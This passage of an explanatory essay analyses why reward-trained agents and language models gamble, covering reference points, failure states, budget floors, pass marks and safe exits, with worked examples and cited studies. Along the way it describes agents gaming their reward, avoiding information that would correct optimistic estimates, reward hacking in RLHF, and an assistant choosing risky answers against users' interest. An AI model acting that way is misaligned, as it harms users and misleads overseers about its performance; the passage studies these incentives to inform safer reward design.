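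Gershman argues that this reward is hard to manipulate through self-deception. An agent that made everything rewarding would soon expect those rewards and stop being surprised. An agent that slowed its learning to prolong the surprise would make worse decisions. The second argument depends on how much slower learning harms the agent's decisions. If the agent can lower its frozen estimate by 10 without changing what it does, its score rises by 10. Gershman also suggests giving some weight to value itself, which would make manipulation less attractive.

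The agent may also protect a high forecast by avoiding bad news. Gershman shows that an agent with overly optimistic estimates expects negative prediction errors, so it has a reason to avoid information that would correct its estimates. An agent that had fallen to 60 but still believed it had 100 might avoid checking its account.

In the agents that Dubey and colleagues trained, subtracting the forecast had a further effect, because the estimate changed as the agent learned. Let Q be the agent's estimate for an action. If the agent gives full weight to the comparison and each step of delay normally reduces a reward's weight by 1%, its estimates settle where

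Q = reward − Q + 0.99 × (best Q at the next step)

Moving the extra Q to the left and dividing by two gives

Q = reward/2 + 0.495 × (best Q at the next step)

The agent therefore becomes much more shortsighted, treating a reward two steps away as worth about a quarter of an immediate one. This can help when food moves, because the agent doesn't build up a high estimate for a place that then no longer has food. The agent would do worse in a task that requires patience.

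A designer can prevent manipulation by using a forecast that a separate system makes before the run and that the agent can't change. But this doesn't solve the gambling problem. If the reward is linear, the forecast has no effect on the best plan, and if the reward is convex over losses, the agent gambles whenever it falls short of the forecast.

### Meeting a target only on average

In all the designs so far, the agent must get as much reward as possible. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) drop that requirement in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The user specifies an acceptable range for the average total of some quantity, and the agent chooses actions that keep the average within it. The target then changes with the agent's circumstances.

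Suppose the agent will have either 130 or 60 after the next step, with equal probability. Its plans can lead to averages between 120 and 136 from 130, and between 50 and 66 from 60. Before the step, it can therefore achieve any average between 85 and 101. If the user asks for 93, the midpoint, the agent will aim for the midpoint of whichever range it ends up with. That is 128 after a rise and 58 after a fall, which average 93.

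Under this design, an agent that has fallen to 60 does not try to get back to 93, because its original target already allowed for the fall. It also has no reason to lower its target secretly, because it gets no reward for exceeding the target. The drawback is that it won't try to do better than the user asked, even when it easily could.

The design removes the motive to gamble but doesn't forbid gambling. A safe plan and a plan that risks everything meet the target equally well if both average 58. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing actions that keep the variance low, but only as an optional addition. When no single action has the right average, their algorithm may also choose at random between one that averages too much and one that averages too little. A designer who wants to prevent long shots should therefore limit the variance explicitly.

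Dima and colleagues' method needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of each result, and they prove that it works only in finite environments where the agent never returns to an earlier state. They report that preliminary experiments with a learned version for a single quantity were promising.

### Reference points in language-model training

Some methods for training language models use a reference point and a value curve modeled on prospect theory. The best known is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO; Ethayarajh et al., 2024), which trains a model on responses that people have labeled good or bad. For each response, it measures how much more likely the model being trained is to produce it than the original model was. The reference point is the average of this difference across the model's responses, and the value curve is convex below that point and concave above it.

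Two successors to the method keep this design. *Step-KTO* (2025) adds feedback on each step of a mathematical solution. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the same curve and reference point to train models that write code.

Removing the reference point from KTO lowered scores by 3.6 points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and by 4.0 points on grade-school mathematics problems. Making the curve concave everywhere lowered them by 9.4 and 11.0 points, so the convex region seems useful in this method. But the curve applies to changes in the probability of a response, not to results such as money won or lost. It determines how strongly each example affects training, so it gives the model no direct reason to gamble when it later performs a task.

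*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) has a closer connection with gambling, because it applies the S-shaped curve to the reward that the model learns to increase. A separate reward model scores each response. The method subtracts the score of a reference response and passes the difference through a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest where the two scores are equal. The curve flattens near 1, which limits the reward a model can get by exploiting scoring errors to reach extreme scores.

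The curve also flattens at the bottom, so it is convex below the reference. A response certain to score 3 below the reference earns 0.05. A riskier response with an even chance of matching the reference or scoring 6 below it has the same average score but earns 0.25 on average. A model that expects to fall short therefore has an incentive to try something risky. This follows from the shape of the curve, but an experiment would have to show whether the incentive is strong enough to affect what models write.

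Taking the logarithm of the reward would remove the convex region. The certain response would then earn −3.05 and the risky approach −3.35. But the penalty for a very bad response would no longer have a limit, which could make training less stable. The KTO results also suggest that a concave curve can reduce performance, at least in that method.

### Agents that imitate people's reference points

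Other recent learners use prospect theory to represent people. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a method that applies the theory each time an agent updates its estimates. Training with many settings of the theory produces agents with different attitudes to risk, without data from real people.

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) compared several reference points in simple two-player games. One was an average of the agent's own past payoffs that moved 5% of the way toward the latest payoff each round. Others came from the agent's learned estimates or from its opponent's payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting no matter what the other does, almost all the agents learned to defect.

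That result is expected with any reference point, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent chooses, and so remains better on any value curve that rises with the payoff. The game is therefore a poor test of whether the reference point matters. In one of two exceptions, a learning agent that compared itself with its opponent cooperated about 10% of the time, and Waldner and colleagues could not explain why.

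A convex loss region can also make learning harder. Many learning algorithms improve an agent's strategy in small steps until no small step helps. The strategy they stop at is the best one if the value function is concave, but may not be if the function is partly convex. *Learning Global Equilibria in Non-Concave Prospect Theoretic Games* (Krishnan K.S., Malfoy and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that avoids this problem for a class of games. The proof requires that every point where the algorithm could stop is optimal, which is not true of all prospect-theoretic games.

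### Does the agent value what its reward function encodes?

A designer may choose a suitable reward function and still get an agent that gambles. Training strengthens behavior that earned reward in the situations the agent encountered, but it doesn't copy the reward function into the agent as a goal. If the agent's wealth only rose during training, the rewards set for falling below the reference point never affected what it learned, so the designer can't predict from the reward function what the agent will do after its first large loss.

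An agent with a linear reward could also learn to chase losses. If bets to recover a loss usually had good odds in training, the agent might learn to bet after every loss, even when the odds were bad. The language models discussed earlier gambled more when prompted to set a target, although nobody had changed their reward function for that experiment.

One agent in the experiments by Dubey and colleagues shows how far behavior can depart from what the reward function favors. It learned from reward minus an aspiration level, on a grid where reaching the food sent it back to the start. It had visited the starting squares so often that its learned estimates of their value were very low, and it began to avoid the food that led back to them. From the square next to the food, it took three steps to get there instead of one, even though its reward function favored the direct route.

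An agent's reference point may be outside its reward function. Waldner and colleagues represented people with agents that learned from untransformed payoffs and applied the prospect-theory curve, with its reference point, only when choosing an action.

Reward still influences behavior in these cases, though less strongly. If training includes many large falls followed by unfavorable bets, an agent with a linear reward earns less on average when it accepts those bets, so training should discourage it from accepting them. A designer could vary both the recorded peak, as in the tests described earlier, and the odds during training, then test the agent with peaks and odds it hasn't seen.

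## Why gambling can survive a reward without a convex loss region

A linear reward has no convex loss region, but an agent that plans ahead also cares about what it can earn later. If falling below some level ends the run, or stops further losses from counting, the agent's expected total reward can be convex around that level even though each reward is linear. The agent may then gamble near that level as if it were a reference point, although nobody chose it as one.

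### A linear reward and one failure state

Yujiao Chen shows this in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*. The agent has some resource S, such as money, and chooses between two actions at each step. The safe action changes S by a fixed amount s. The risky action adds w with probability p and otherwise subtracts l. The reward is the change in S, and the agent doesn't distort probabilities. If S reaches zero or less, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave, and receives a fixed value F.

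The value of the best plan from any level, V(S), follows from the Bellman equation. It adds the next reward to the value of wherever the agent lands, and takes the better action:

V(S) = the larger of

- safe: s + β × V(S + s)
- risky: p × (w + β × V(S + w)) + (1 − p) × (−l + β × V(S − l))

V(S) equals F whenever S is zero or less. The discount factor β is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step away.

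In a declining environment, both actions lose on average, and the risky one loses more. In Chen's example, the safe action loses 16. The risky one gains 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 50, for an average loss of 18. The discount factor is 0.95, and failure has a value of −100,000.

Suppose the agent is at 10. The safe action takes it to −6 and ends the run, for a total value of −95,016. The risky action ends the run with probability 0.6, but otherwise takes the agent to 40, where it can take two safe steps before it has to gamble again. Solving the equation gives the risky action a value of about −86,800, so the agent gambles. On average, gambling extends the run from one step to about three. Gambling only delays failure, but each step of delay reduces the weight of the penalty by 5%.

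The same reasoning applies at every level from 1 to 16, because a safe step from any of them ends the run. At 17, a safe step leaves the agent with 1 and another chance to gamble, so it plays safe. Chen tested 69 declining environments, and in all of them the best policy was to gamble in the states nearest failure.

Chen notes that the value curve in these environments has no convex region above zero. The bend comes from the boundary. Landing on −6 has the same future value as landing on −40, so once a safe step would end the run anyway, a larger fall adds only to the immediate loss.

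Whether the agent gambles also depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for failure were 100 in this example, the agent at 10 would take the safe step, because it would lose less by ending the run than by continuing. Gambling from 10 is the better choice only if the penalty is more than about 360. A designer who raises the penalty to make the agent careful could therefore cause the gambling.

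### The same boundary can make an agent cautious

In a growing environment, both actions gain on average. Chen's example has a safe action that gains 1 and a risky action that gains 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise loses 30, for an average gain of 5.1. Yet the agent chooses the safe action in all 30 states nearest failure, because a loss from any of them would end a profitable run.

The value curve is convex in those 30 states, so the agent would accept a small fair bet that couldn't end the run. It avoids the boundary rather than risk in general. Farther from the boundary, where it takes the risky action, a loss of 30 lowers the value of its position 2.23 times as much as a gain of 24 raises it. If gains and losses were the same size, the ratio would still be 2.14. An observer could easily mistake this for loss aversion, although the agent has none.

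To check whether an agent could learn this behavior without knowing the rules, Chen used Q-learning, which estimates each action's value by trial and error. After 500,000 runs, the agent's estimates correlated with the exact values at 0.98 in growth and 1.00 in decline, and it gambled and played safe in the same regions as the exact solution. The gambling should be easy to learn in this example, since the two actions at 10 differ in value by more than 8,000. Random noise up to half the size of the risky loss didn't remove either pattern.

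The model has one resource, two actions and one boundary, and Chen leaves larger learning systems to future work. The result shows that a failure state is enough to produce gambling, but not that people gamble for this reason.

### A reward that can't fall below a floor

Chen's agent gambles because failure is terrible, but an agent can also gamble because the penalty for failure is too small. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that stop when their budget runs out and can't lose more than they have.

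In their example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user leaves when it runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme one. The table shows the average reward when one round is left and satisfaction is 10.

| Action | Possible results | True average | Average if losses stop at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | Always +1 | 1 | 1 |
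| Moderate answer | 90% +10, 10% −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% +10, 5% −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The user would be best off with the moderate answer, but the assistant gives the extreme one. It would do so at any satisfaction level below 50. Above 50, it has enough to lose that the possible −100 outweighs the extreme answer's slightly better chance of success. So 50 works like a reference point, though it appears nowhere in the reward function.

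Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave language models a budget of $1 and a choice between a coin that always pays $1 and one that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game stopped if the money ran out. With three rounds to play, taking the risky coin first gives an average final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for taking the safe coin first. With ten rounds, the safe coin is the better first choice, with an average of $11 compared with $10.

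Three reasoning models from early 2025 chose the risky coin in the short game and the safe one in the long game. Two models without extended reasoning chose the safe coin in both games. When told to answer quickly, the reasoning models also chose the safe coin in the short game. The researchers offer these results as illustrations rather than statistical evidence, but the results suggest that better planning can make an agent more likely to gamble if the rules reward it.

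### A deadline with a pass mark

Suppose the agent at 60 earns a reward of 1 if it has at least 100 at the deadline and nothing otherwise. At each step it can add 10 for certain, or take a gamble that adds 40 with probability 0.3 and otherwise loses 10. The gamble adds 5 on average, less than the certain 10, so an agent with a linear reward would never take it.

With four steps left, the agent with the pass mark doesn't gamble either, because four safe steps bring it to exactly 100. With three steps left, safe steps alone would leave it at 90, so its best plan includes gambling and succeeds 51% of the time. With one or two steps left, its chance of success is 30%. The agent's wealth and the mark are the same in each case, so only the time left determines whether it gambles.

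Biologists have long used this logic. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) describes a model by Stephens of a small bird in winter that must eat enough to survive the night. The bird should take risks if it would otherwise fall short, and avoid them if it is just above the requirement. Evidence from animals is mixed, according to *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*. People in laboratory games with a minimum score usually behave as the model predicts. *Keep your budget together! Investigating determinants on risky decision-making about losses* describes one such game, in which players chose the risky option more often when they needed more points.

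de Courson and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, in a survey of 472 adults in France and Britain. As people felt less secure about their home, job and basic needs, their willingness to take hypothetical gambles first fell and then rose. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers used income relative to unavoidable costs. But income failed to cover those costs in only 1.6% of responses, so that measure could reveal little about people below the threshold.

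### Removal below a set score

The threat of dismissal made some fund managers careful because they had valuable jobs to lose. But poor results can lower the value of the job until the threat no longer works. In *Risking Other People's Money*, DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi (2014) study a manager whose effort investors can't see. To encourage effort, the investors reduce the manager's promised future pay after poor results, and dismiss the manager when that pay reaches zero.

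The manager can secretly raise profits by taking on a small risk of disaster, for instance by selling insurance against a market crash. In a numerical example by DeMarzo and colleagues, gambling this way gains the manager 2 a year but carries a 5% yearly chance of a disaster that would wipe out the promised pay. Gambling is therefore worthwhile for a manager with 20 in promised pay, who gives up an average of 1 a year, but not for one with 50, who gives up 2.5.

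The agent therefore starts gambling when promised pay falls below 40. If the disaster's probability were 1% a year, that threshold would be 200, so gambles that risk rare disasters are the hardest to deter. Because these gambles usually succeed, they can look like good management for years.

Investors could always keep promised pay above 40, but then they would have less room to punish poor work. If outsiders can see when a disaster has struck, investors can instead reward managers whose firms survive it. A manager with promised pay of 25 would need a bonus of 15, which costs only 0.75 a year on average. But DeMarzo and colleagues find that when promised pay is low enough, investors do better by letting the manager gamble than by paying to prevent it.

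### Penalties that grow with the error

Penalizing worse failures more heavily does nothing if the agent can't lose more than it has. For the assistant with a budget of 10, a penalty of 1,000 for a disastrous answer counts the same as a penalty of 100. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer must instead reward an alternative that can't lead to the disaster. Here, that means raising the reward for a neutral reaction from 1 to more than 9, so that the assistant asks for more detail. The user then gets an average benefit of 1, whereas a moderate answer would have given 7.

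Graded penalties work better if the agent always bears them. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained language models to state their confidence with each answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average if it states 20%, and −0.45 if it states 90%.

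This gives the model a reason to admit that an answer is a long shot, but not to withhold it, since an honestly labeled guess still earns slightly more than zero. That may be enough when a person reads the answer before acting on it, but not when the answer is itself an action, such as deleting a database.

### A safe way to stop

An agent has less reason to gamble if it can stop before it fails. In Chen's declining example, suppose the penalty is 80,000 for an orderly shutdown and 100,000 for failure. The agent then takes safe steps until the next one would end the run, and shuts down without ever gambling. Any shutdown penalty below about 86,800 would remove the gambling, but if the penalty were below 320, the agent would shut down at once, however far it was from failure.

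*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. When only success earns reward, even a hopeless attempt is at least as good as giving up. The researchers therefore give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount c between 0 and 1 for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know" or undoing changes. An attempt should then be worthwhile only if its chance of success is above c.

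Standard training methods handled this reward badly. In a maze with an easily reached safe square, an agent given a fallback reward of 0.4 learned within a few training steps to choose the safe square every time. At 0.1, it almost never chose the safe square. Early in training, the agent rarely solves the maze, so a large fallback reward looks better than trying, and an agent that stops trying can't improve.

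Arora and colleagues avoid this by training the model to maximize

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(chance of avoiding an error)

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model to try. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points.

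The formula's drawback is that it makes long shots rarer but doesn't eliminate them. If a model can't improve its 10% chance on some task and c is 0.8, the original reward is highest when the model never attempts the task, while the new formula is highest when the model attempts it about 22% of the time.

A safe exit can even create a reason to gamble. Suppose the agent at 60 can stop at any time and receive 50 in place of whatever it has left. If it tosses a fair coin for 40, it ends up with 100 after a win, or stops and takes the 50 after a loss. That averages 75, which is more than 60, so it tosses. *Risk taking by entrepreneurs* (Hopenhayn and Vereshchagina, 2003) found this effect in a model of business owners who can quit and take a job. Even owners who dislike risk take fair gambles when their wealth is near the level at which they would quit. The published version (Vereshchagina and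 Hopenhayn, 2009) adds that impatience strengthens the effect.

The designer can prevent this by subtracting the full amount of any loss from the payment for stopping. But then an agent that has already lost a lot has less reason to stop. In Chen's example, the exit doesn't cause this problem because an agent that gambles and falls below zero can no longer use it.

### No cliff at the pass mark

With a pass mark of 100, an agent at 60 that can take a fair bet between 0 and 100 has a 60% chance of passing. The designer could remove its reason to bet by giving it a reward of 0.6 for finishing at 60. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018) prove a general version of this result in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*. An agent that can add fair gambles to its results can always earn the concave envelope of its pay scheme, so an employer does at least as well by offering a concave scheme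 from the start. If the agent is risk-neutral and its pay has a floor, a linear scheme is best.

Employers like pass marks because they seem to get effort for less money. Suppose an agent produces either 60 or 100, and effort raises the chance of 100 from 50% to 80%. The agent will make the effort only if doing so raises its expected pay by at least 6. If the agent can't gamble, a bonus of 20 for reaching 100 is enough, and it costs the employer 16 on average. Paying the agent half of its output gives it the same incentive but costs 46 on average.

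Once the agent can gamble, the bonus loses this advantage. An agent that finishes at 60 can still win the bonus 60% of the time, so effort matters less, and the employer has to offer a bonus of 50. The average cost is then 46, the same as under the linear scheme, which gives the agent no reason to gamble.

The designer of an artificial agent doesn't pay for its rewards, but partial credit has other drawbacks. A proof with one false step may be worthless, and an agent that earns 0.9 for it may learn to hand in proofs that are nearly right. For such tasks, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes keeping right-or-wrong grading but penalizing wrong answers and stating in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, answering has a better expected score than "I don't know" only above 75%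 confidence. Several national exams have used such penalties.

### What a different reference point would change

If the designer of Chen's declining example measured each reward from the expected loss of 16, a safe step would count as zero. At a level of 10, the safe action would be worth −95,000 and the gamble still about −86,800. The agent would gamble as before, because the new reference point wouldn't change what happens at the boundary. Only a different boundary, a lower failure penalty or a way to stop would help prevent the gamble.

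A pass mark is different, because it is part of the reward and the designer may be free to move it. Lowering it from 100 to 60 would make the agent at 60 cautious. But if the mark reflects a real need, such as the food a bird requires to survive the night, lowering the mark doesn't reduce the need, and the remedy is more time or more food.

When losses have a floor, the designer can give the agent a larger budget. In the last round, the assistant would choose the moderate answer if its satisfaction were above 50. An agent with a larger budget can also lose more, though. A longer horizon can help too, as it can with fund managers, but Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that an agent with a small budget and a long horizon can become too cautious. For example, the assistant would keep asking for more detail, earning 1 a round, until it had enough satisfaction to risk an answer.
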